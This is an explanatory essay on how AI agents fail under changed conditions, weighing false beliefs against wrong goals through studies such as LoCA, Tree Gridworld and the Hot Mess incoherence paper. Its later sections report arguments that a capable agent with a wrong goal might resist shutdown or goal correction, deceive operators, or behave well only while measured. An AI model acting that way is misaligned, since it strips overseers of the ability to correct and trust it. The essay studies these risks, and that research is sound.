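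Old experience can interfere with retraining. Agents like DreamerV3 keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which they draw random samples for training. After a sudden change, most of the buffer describes conditions that no longer hold. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) compared three responses to such a change in a simulated two-legged walker. One agent kept training on its full buffer of about 150,000 steps. Another discarded all but the latest 10,000 steps. The third agent reset the part of its network that predicts the effects of its actions and relearned it from scratch. The table shows their average returns.

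| Change | Frames since the change | Keeps all data | Discards old data | Relearns the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors at half strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motors at half strength | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The agent that kept all its data never recovered, but discarding data isn't always best. When Yang raised gravity by only half, the performance of the agent that kept everything returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. Discarding the old data did harm because much of it was still valid. An agent therefore has to notice a change and judge how large it is.

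The best agents in the table earned only about half of what the walker had earned before the change, although doubled gravity may make a higher score impossible. The figures average three runs that all started from the same trained agent, and Yang triggered the responses at the known moment of the change. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the agent detected the change itself within 1,000 frames and recovered just as well.

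All these agents kept receiving rewards while they retrained, so their recovery doesn't show that their goals had been sound all along.

### Estimating which conditions apply

Retraining takes thousands of steps because the agent has to learn how the new conditions work. If designers can foresee the kinds of change an agent will face, they can train it under many variations and let it work out which one it is in. Yang cites Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for legged robots, as an example. The robot uses its recent experience to estimate a compact description of its load, wear and terrain, and the policy adjusts its movements accordingly.

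Suppose a robot's motor is either sound or worn. Each command moves the robot 10 cm on average if the motor is sound and 5 cm if it is worn, with a standard deviation of 5 cm in both cases. The robot starts out 99% confident that the motor is sound. If it then moves an average of 5 cm per command, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a worn motor from 1% to 60% after 10 commands, and to 99.6% after 20. The robot practised walking with a worn motor in training, so it doesn't have to learn how to do that now.

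For the same reason, a worn motor is no longer out of distribution for this robot. If it loses a leg but can only estimate how worn a motor is, it will choose the level of wear that fits best and may still fall over.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a related method on language-model agents in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*. A model that has learned to click "Search" buttons may try to click one on a website where the button is called "Go". Chen and colleagues add a list of numbers to the model's last internal layer and adjust it at every turn so that the model gets better at predicting the text it has already received. This makes names on the page more likely to appear in the model's next command. They reset the list to zero for each new task.

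With Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, this method raised success from 17% to 18% on web tasks and from 21.6% to 25.2% on simulated airline customer service. On GitLab, one of the websites, success fell from 20% to 16%. The method can help a model use the right name for a button, but it isn't designed to teach the model what the button does.

### Switching to a stored strategy

An agent can also keep its old strategies in case it needs them again. Domberg and Schildbach describe an early system by da Silva and colleagues that has a separate predictor and policy for each set of conditions it has met. When conditions change, the system looks for a stored predictor that fits the new ones. If none is accurate enough, it creates a new predictor and policy and trains them only on experience gathered after the change. A courier with such a system could have one plan for an open bridge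 and another for a closed one, and learning the second wouldn't overwrite the first.

The drawback is that the system has to learn every new situation from scratch. In the first 30,000 frames of doubled gravity, for example, Yang's relearning agent earned about 100 points less than the agent that just kept training. But Yang changed the conditions only once, so the experiment couldn't measure the main advantage of stored strategies, which is that an agent can reuse them when old conditions return.

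### Revising a plan from text

Language-model agents can use new information without further training. When a tool call fails, the error message becomes part of the *context*, the text the model takes as input when it generates its next action. If the message shows that a field is now called "destination_city", the next call can use that name. The correction lasts only as long as the message stays in the context.

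An agent can often learn from an error message what went wrong but not what would work. Chen and colleagues therefore let an agent explore each environment before it receives any tasks. A language model invents about ten things to try, such as searching for a flight without choosing a date. The agent tries them, and a model turns the result of each action into a short rule, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removes trivial and repeated rules, and the rest go into the context for every later task.

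On tasks that involve calling functions over several turns, the rules raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 55.5% to 64%. The agent could already read the results of its earlier calls, including any errors, so the improvement is what exploration added beyond that feedback. Results on WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, were more mixed.

| Website | Number of tasks | GPT-4.1 without rules | GPT-4.1 with rules |
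|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Several sites in one task | 48 | 2% | 23% |

Chen and colleagues report an overall rise from 30% to 35%. But weighting each site's figures by its number of tasks gives about 34% without the rules and 35% with them, so the overall gain may be only about one percentage point. The largest improvement, on tasks that involve several sites, amounts to about 10 extra tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rules add little on simple sites, which work much as a model would predict, and that the longer context may slightly hurt performance there.

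The rules describe only what actions do, and the agent that collected them didn't know what users would ask for. So where the rules improved performance, the agent they helped had probably been pursuing the right goal with a poor understanding of the site.

### Does a local correction change the whole plan?

An agent that corrects its belief about one place may also have to change what it does in others. When a bridge closes, a courier has to change the route from every street where the best route used the bridge, including streets the courier hasn't visited since. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures whether agents can do this. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the test, drawing on neuroscience experiments that distinguish modes of learning in rodents and humans. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues,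 2022) simplified it.

The agent can end an episode at either of two places, T1 or T2. At first T1 is worth 4 points and T2 is worth 2, so the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. Then the value of T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only inside a small zone around T1 that it can't leave. The researchers test it from starting points all over the map. To pass, it has to head for T2 from places where it hasn't trained since the change.

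This version of LoCA changes the reward but not the effects of actions, which makes it similar to the outcome devaluation tests that psychologists run on rats. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) criticises this limitation and proposes a harder version in which the transitions change too. The original test is still relevant to means that stop working, because an agent that learns a bridge is closed has to update its plans in the same way as one that learns a reward has changed.

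Wan and colleagues first tested three simple agents with learned models in a grid world. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted. At every step, it used its model to recalculate the value of a randomly chosen square anywhere on the map. Another agent recalculated only the value of the square it was standing on, so what it learned about T1 never changed its values for squares outside the zone. The third agent's model predicted two steps ahead as if the agent would continue to behave as it had in training.

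The two agents that failed had only partly revised their plans. They mostly moved back and forth during the tests and usually earned nothing. An agent with no model did better with an outdated plan, because it kept going to T1 and collecting 1 point.

Two agents based on neural networks, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed when Wan and colleagues tested them on a simulated arm with two targets. DreamerV2 continued to overestimate T1 if it kept the old experience in its replay buffer. When the researchers cleared the buffer, it learned the new value of T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. PlaNet behaved similarly. MuZero, known for strong results on Atari games, had failed an earlier version of the test.

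*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce this problem. Early in training, the agent learns which states are only a few steps apart. Once it has enough records from one neighbourhood, each new record replaces the oldest one nearby. Outdated records of T1 therefore disappear while records of T2 remain. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better with this method.

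Their agent stops updating its measure of distance early in training. If a bridge closed later, the agent would still treat the two banks as neighbours, and might discard valid records from one bank after visiting the other. A more recent review, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026), discusses agents that learn a world model during use and plan with it across a series of tasks. It concludes that evaluations of these agents don't establish whether they can revise the relations that have changed while keeping those that are still valid.

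### When an agent's success changes its world

So far, the changes have come from outside the agent. In Tree Gridworld, a simulation by Shah and colleagues, the agent causes the change itself. It earns a point for every tree it chops, and it learns continuously, without the world ever resetting. There is room for ten trees. If *n* trees are standing, the probability that a new one appears at the next step is

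r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The probability is 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million (*r*_min) with none.

At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees. Its reward rises as it becomes more skilful, until it has cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world that run in parallel. Its reward then stays near zero for a long time. If all the copies were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere among them only about once every 3,900 steps. Eventually the agent learns to spare the last few trees, and the forest recovers. By the end of training it mostly leaves trees alone when six or fewer are standing, and chops much more readily when there are seven or more. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set *r*_min to zero, and the agent never recovered.

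They describe this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent's behaviour when its reward peaked fits the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible. But the agent may instead have had the intended goal, to chop as many trees as possible in the long run, and a false belief that trees grow back quickly. That belief was true while the agent was still clumsy, when a felled tree usually grew back within about four steps, but it became false because the agent got better at chopping.

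The agent's recovery fits both explanations, because the training could have corrected either a goal or a belief. A third possibility is that the agent had learned about regrowth but gave later rewards too little weight to wait for it.

A better test would give the agent facts about regrowth without any rewards. Shah and colleagues' agent has no transition model to correct, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an agent that has one. Once the new agent started cutting down too many trees, they could train its transition model on recordings of bare worlds and leave its reward model unchanged. If it then began to spare the last trees, its belief about regrowth had probably been the problem.

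### Errors that can't be undone

With zero regrowth, the agent can learn that felling the last tree was a mistake only by felling it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the general difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions and can't tell which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. No trial-and-error method can guarantee a good result here.

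One solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines μₜ(x, y) as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t* if the agent takes action *y* in situation *x*. The agent's chance of getting safely through all *T* steps is the product of these probabilities. The aim is for this chance to approach the mentor's as *T* grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

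The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations, so they assume *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Using advice from a similar situation *x*′ changes the risk only slightly. The constant *L* determines how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations become less similar.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose *L* is 1 and situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 1,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 100 questions in 100,000 steps has to guess in at least 900 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. It will take about 45,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 4,000. Its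 chance of avoiding catastrophe is well under 1 in 10,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps faces near-certain catastrophe as *T* grows.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The researchers' algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy in an approximation of this class, and usually follows one that has predicted the mentor well. It asks the mentor questions at random times to update the weights. It also asks when the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the other questions limit how dangerous each mistake can be. As *T* grows, the difference between the agent's and the mentor's chance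 of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

The 2025 paper extends this to earning reward as well as staying safe. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes every decision alone, so an agent that ended up in "Hell" would get no credit for making the best of it. Under similar assumptions, both the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

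T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

or more slowly, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Per step, both therefore go to zero, but often very slowly. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the formula allows questions on about 3% of steps if *n* is 1, 53% if *n* is 10, and 93% if *n* is 100.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It also has to see the complete state of the environment.

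The guarantee covers new situations only if the agent can recognise them as new, which matters when its beliefs are outdated. A courier who can't see from the junction that the bridge has closed will follow advice from before the closure and have no reason to ask again.

### When repair fails

Repair depends on feedback, and an agent may not get any. In a bare world with no regrowth, no action earns a reward, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. Many agents in ordinary use also receive no rewards. If a language-model agent sends a report to an address that nobody reads any more, and no error message comes back, it gets no feedback to learn from.

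Feedback can also be misleading. A mentor who doesn't know that the bridge has closed will send the courier there again, and the guarantees are only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent received accurate penalties, but its partner's misleading example seems to have influenced its behavior more.

Even with good feedback, the agent may run out of time. Domberg and Schildbach's model car could crash repeatedly during the 8 minutes it needed to learn to drive steadily, but a full-sized car with passengers could not. KataGo often recognised the danger to its looped group only when no change of plan could save it.

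Finally, an agent may repair its strategy in a way that serves a different goal. Continued training can correct the transition model but also damage the reward model. Wan and colleagues saw this in another neural-network agent, which they trained near T1 after the value of T1 had dropped. If training continued long enough, its model completely forgot the reward at T2. Such an agent would have lost part of its goal while adapting to the change.

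Designers could freeze the reward model during repairs, which would protect the goal if the effects of actions were all that had changed. But in the LoCA test the rewards change, so an agent with a frozen reward model would keep heading for T1.

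## Which failure is more likely, failed means or a wrong goal?

There is a long-running dispute about which failure is more likely. One side holds that capabilities generalize further than alignment, where alignment means pursuing the goal the designers intended, so capable agents in new situations should fail mostly through wrong goals. This side reasons that a courier who keeps driving to a closed bridge may learn that it is closed, but one who only wants to go north, and gets there, meets nothing that would change this wish. The other side thinks goals are easier to learn, so most failures should come from failed means.

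### What corrects a belief, and what corrects a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He argues that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like and which actions have which effects. If an agent gets this wrong, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Training constrains goals much less, because a goal that scores well on the training cases will survive, however badly it does elsewhere.

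Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that many kinds of training lead to good capabilities, because agents learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan from very different tasks. Soares calls the purpose these abilities serve a "free parameter", since nothing similar steers training towards the designers' goal. Soares also expects growing capability to undo earlier safety training. An agent that has learned to let its operators shut it down may work out, once it plans well enough, that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal.

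Both writers rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and the abilities it produced worked as far away as the Moon. But people did not adopt the spread of their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, mentions the rival view that evolution did fairly well, because humans have not died out and most still want children. The reviewer thinks that evolution differs too much from AI training to settle the matter.

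A more recent essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the company Goodfire AI, contrasts two flaws. Suppose a model has learned from skewed training data that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always starts with 2. When it later models a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it finds the error and recalculates. Suppose instead that training meant to make the model nice has also made it want people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and may decide to keep it.

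The logarithm belief is close to capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense, and the example shows why such a failure might not last. But the argument is mainly about how long errors persist, not how often they arise. It also assumes that the agent gets feedback, and KataGo's practice games gave it very little about looped groups. The essay partly allows for this, since its agents correct themselves only when they can see that their method isn't working.

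The essay also argues that many wrong goals come from training that rewards the wrong thing, such as agreeable answers over sincere ones. A model that learns to be agreeable this way has a wrong goal, but it hasn't misgeneralized. Evidence that wrong goals are common is therefore not always evidence that goal misgeneralization is common.

### Why goals might be easier to learn

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, observes that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one and children know what they want well before they can get it. In systems trained on human feedback, the part that scores outcomes is often a small addition to the large network that performs the task. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people often discuss them.

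Millidge adds that uncertainty about values is easier to handle than uncertainty about means. A cautious system can treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad. An agent unsure about means has no such simple rule, because it has to explore to find out what works.

These are good reasons to expect capable systems to understand what people want. Whether the systems will want it too is a separate question, and Millidge admits to not fully understanding how designers could instil values in an agent that acts partly from habit. Millidge also warns that a policy that optimizes directly against a reward model may find flaws in it, as the planner did in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment.

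Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals will misgeneralize to some degree but expects this to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train on more varied situations. An agent that knows only mazes may come to value keys for their own sake, but a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, it answered that this would be inefficient because the game gives points only for opened chests.

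That answer shows that the model understood the point of the game, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would pursue while playing. Soares had said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would be little evidence of how hard alignment is. Varied training should also make false beliefs about means rarer. So even if Thorstad is right about goals, failed means could be either more or less common than wrong goals.

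Language models have shown at least a mild version of the problem. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, in which the computer asks the user for each value before answering. When the problem was just 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" first. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before it answers. The mistake is harmless, and ten examples is very little to learn from. Gopher might instead have had the intended goal but falsely believed that this user, like the earlier ones, had something to add.

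Newer experiments test how far trained values generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models that received extra training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The training affected their behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents. In less similar chat tests, models trained on either kind of document were about equally aligned, and somewhat more aligned than models with no extra training. Neither kind made a detectable difference when the models worked as agents.

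*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents that discuss a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could develop different values if the earlier documents discussed different specs. This fits the claim that training leaves the goal partly undetermined. The method also gives designers a way to influence the goal, and it substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents. But to show whether goals or capabilities generalize further, researchers would also have to measure how well the models kept their skills under the same changes.

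### How much the agent does on its own

According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the two sides partly have different kinds of agent in mind. The optimists picture people who stay involved and say what they want whenever a new option appears. People can do this even for things nobody yet knows how to do. For example, most people have a firm view about whether anyone should create a super-plague.

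The pessimists picture an agent that thinks of new ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them without supervision. Each round opens up options that its training never covered, so the agent creates its own distribution shift. Its ways of testing ideas still work in these new situations, because experiments and logic work everywhere, but nothing comparable keeps its goal in line with what the designers meant. The reviewer leans towards the pessimists and thinks that observing systems that don't yet learn this way can't settle the question.

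On this account, no single ratio describes how often the two failures occur. The same agent might fail mostly through false beliefs if someone checks its work every hour, and mostly through a wrong goal if it runs unsupervised for a year.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached a related question by experiment. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

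Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose three couriers each make four trips to deliver a parcel to house number 10, and the error on each trip is the squared distance from the right house.

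| Houses visited | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The first two couriers have the same average error, but the first always makes the same mistake and the second is right on average. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues split the error in a similar way, using the probability the model gives each answer. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared this with passing all of them.

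Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-relevant behaviour. They also trained small networks on an artificial task.

The clearest result is that, on all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To test this, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

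Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it more, because averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E*. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, since it can't go back and try the same step again.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Total error fell with size in both cases.

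In the artificial task, networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell a lot and variance fell more slowly. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Of their results, this one comes closest to showing that means fail more readily than goals. But the networks were trained on a single objective and saw only correct steps towards it, so they had little chance to learn a different one.

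Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about goals that designers train into a system by mistake. If a model gets better at pursuing its training objective, a growing share of its remaining error will come from any difference between that objective and what the designers wanted.

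### The argument over "incoherence"

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the everyday sense of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent because over 99.9% of its error is variance, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. The measure would also count a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same wrong answer to everything.

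One of the paper's authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, agreed about the broken model but defended the measure, saying it describes what a model's errors look like, however rare they are. Sohl-Dickstein would be reassured if a powerful model's errors were nearly all variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ from one run to the next. The exception is a model that its developers have directly trained to pursue a harmful goal.

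Another reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. It also listed things the study had not measured, such as whether the errors within a single attempt are related. That omission matters for agents because one that picks a different wrong plan in each run, but sticks to it throughout, would score as incoherent and could still do a lot of purposeful damage.

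The post's author also complains about the emphasis on model size. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three settings in the paper's summary showed incoherence rising with intelligence. One was the artificial task, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, machines, organizations and well-known humans. The results still support the modest claim that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

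Another objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small networks in the artificial task ended up in the wrong place on average, but nobody thinks reaching it was their goal. The post's author therefore distinguishes a lack of ability from a "propensity" to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true of behaviour, which is all the study measures, but the objection still applies if we want to know whether the model's goal was wrong.

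The two also disagree about deceptive models, which behave well during tests in order to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein counts them as a clear case of bias, because they would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. The post's author answers that such a model would look friendly, with incoherent errors, as long as anyone was measuring it.

Variance also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent may read an important warning early in a long task and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for the warning, though one command would have found it. Or it may take the warning into account and still choose badly. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to check for dangers first. If the agent still fails after both changes, a wrong goal is a more likely cause.

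### Consistent mistakes about means

David Johnston, commenting under the post, argued that the study could bear on the wider dispute because an agent with powerful general abilities and a wrong goal would fail consistently. It should know which action serves that goal best and choose it every time. Errors that vary from run to run are therefore some evidence against the picture that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though Johnston considers the evidence extremely weak so far.

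The inference doesn't work in reverse, because failed means can also produce consistent errors. In the table above, the courier who always stops at house 13 may like that house or may have misread the label. Either way, the bias is 3 and the variance is 0.

The bias in the study can therefore include capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense as well as goal misgeneralization. Variance mostly captures slips, distraction and guesswork. These fit only the broad sense of capability misgeneralization, if they involve misgeneralization at all. Most of the tasks were standard benchmarks, and the researchers did not compare familiar conditions with changed ones. The study shows that errors become less consistent over long tasks, but it doesn't measure whether false beliefs or wrong goals cause the consistent errors.

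To find out, researchers could extend the method by measuring a model's bias after a change in its environment, telling it exactly what had changed, and measuring again. If the courier at house 13 goes to house 10 after someone reads the label aloud, the whole bias came from a false belief. Any bias that remained might come from a wrong goal or from the model's inability to use the information.

### What a fair count would need

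Nobody has yet counted how often each failure occurs across a representative set of agents and changes. Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They describe two as found "in the wild". One is the agent that followed a misleading partner. The other, which they list only as a possible example, is InstructGPT, an early chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers.

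The best-known cases of failed means are also unrepresentative, because researchers went looking for KataGo's false belief and chose the changes to the Atari games by hand. Accident reports are no more representative, because people rarely write about an agent that kept working after a tool changed.

Shah and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to list the features that never vary in a training environment, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun, then vary them one at a time and record what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. If researchers tested 300 features chosen at random and found no case, they could be fairly confident that the true fraction was below 1%.

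Researchers could use the same trials to count failed means. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. Once the pandemic starts, it keeps booking restaurants although it knows she would prefer a video call, so its goal is wrong. Another assistant might book the same restaurant because it wrongly believes she still likes to eat out. A study that recorded only the bookings would count the two as the same failure.

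Sorting the failures would require a very accurate test, particularly if one kind is rare. If 95 of 100 failures come from false beliefs and 5 from wrong goals, a test that classifies 90% of each kind correctly will attribute about 14 failures to wrong goals. That is nearly three times the true number, and most of those 14 will have been caused by false beliefs.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to count cases or hours. Suppose 100 agents run for a year, each forms ten false beliefs that it corrects within an hour, and one of the agents has a wrong goal all year. There would be 1,000 cases of failed means and one of a wrong goal, but the failed means would last at most 1,000 hours in total, and the wrong goal would last 8,760. Even if false beliefs are far more common, Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that wrong goals persist.

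The answer may change as systems improve, which is why Shah and colleagues also want to know how goal misgeneralization varies with scale. Thorstad expects it to become rarer. Soares expects alignment to look fine until capabilities start to generalize very widely, and then to fail. Both predictions fit a low rate of wrong goals in present systems, so researchers would have to repeat the count with each new generation of models.

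## Which failure is more dangerous?

The usual view is that wrong goals are more dangerous than capability failures. According to *2-D Robustness*, a capable agent with the wrong goal might hinder attempts to shut it down. Langosco and colleagues add that such an agent can use its skills to "visit arbitrarily bad states", and may deceive its operators because deception helps with many goals. They think capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence". Shah and colleagues point to their sphere-visiting agent, which lost more reward by skilfully following a misleading partner than it would have by standing still.

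All three compare wrong goals with capability failures in the broad sense, where the agent breaks down or acts at random. An agent that keeps the intended goal but has false beliefs about how to reach it can instead carry out a long, skilful plan that does harm. Even the sphere-visiting agent may be an example, if its only false belief was about its partner.

### Why an incomplete goal can be so costly

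Langosco and colleagues base their remark about arbitrarily bad states on a theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). The paper describes the world by *L* attributes that people care about, such as wealth or health. People's utility *U* rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with each attribute. A robot receives a *proxy*, a goal that rewards some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

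The theorem requires that for every level of utility *u*, the set

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is *compact*, which here means that it has limits in every direction and includes its own edges. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, the robot will eventually push utility below *u*, however low *u* is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

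The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the proxy among those with a utility of at least *u*, which exists by compactness. From that state, the robot can lower an attribute the proxy omits and spend the freed resources on one it includes. This raises the proxy further, so the states the robot prefers most all have a utility below *u*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem using a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

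| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system raises utility at first because revenue and engagement start so low. Utility peaks at 20, the highest value possible, and then falls below where it started. The loss is modest here because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity and well-being below zero. It would be much larger if each extra unit of revenue reduced well-being by twice as much as the one before. Ten units of revenue would then reduce well-being by 1,023 units.

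The theorem's implications for trained agents are limited because it assumes that the robot never stops optimizing and that its goal never changes. A courier who only wants to reach the northern edge of town stops on arrival, and the CoinRun agent stops at the wall, so neither has a reason to use up everything else. The theorem also assumes that designers wrote the goal down incompletely, so it applies to a goal learned in training only if that goal has the same open-ended form.

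A false belief can also produce the same loss. Suppose the designers put all four attributes into the goal, but the system wrongly believes that its recommendations don't affect diversity or well-being. It will then rank its options only by revenue and engagement, just like the system with the incomplete goal. If both systems later learn that their recommendations are reducing well-being, this gives only the system with the complete goal a reason to change them.

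An agent with the intended goal can therefore cause only harm it doesn't foresee, while an agent with a wrong goal may also cause harm it does foresee. This difference seems a better basis for the usual view than the contrast between disasters and accidents.

### Who resists correction?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy at regular intervals. At each update, they choose the attributes for which a unit of resources would add the most utility. In the example, they would start with revenue and engagement and step in when all four attributes reach 5. The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can waste resources, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

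An agent must also let people change its goal. It may have a reason not to, whether its current goal is wrong or the one its designers intended, because a new goal would lead it to stop pursuing the current one. A courier who wants only to deliver parcels would want to avoid being called back to the depot, even with a perfect map, because the recall would stop the deliveries. The argument about shutdown therefore distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization only if the intended goal includes accepting correction.

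A false belief can stop even a courier that is willing to obey a recall, because it may take the message for a hoax. This should be easier to correct than a wish to avoid recall, because the firm can prove that the message is genuine.

Another possible remedy is a robot that leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to build, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. It would also need true beliefs about what its actions affect. A system that wrongly believes its recommendations don't affect well-being would try to leave well-being alone and fail.

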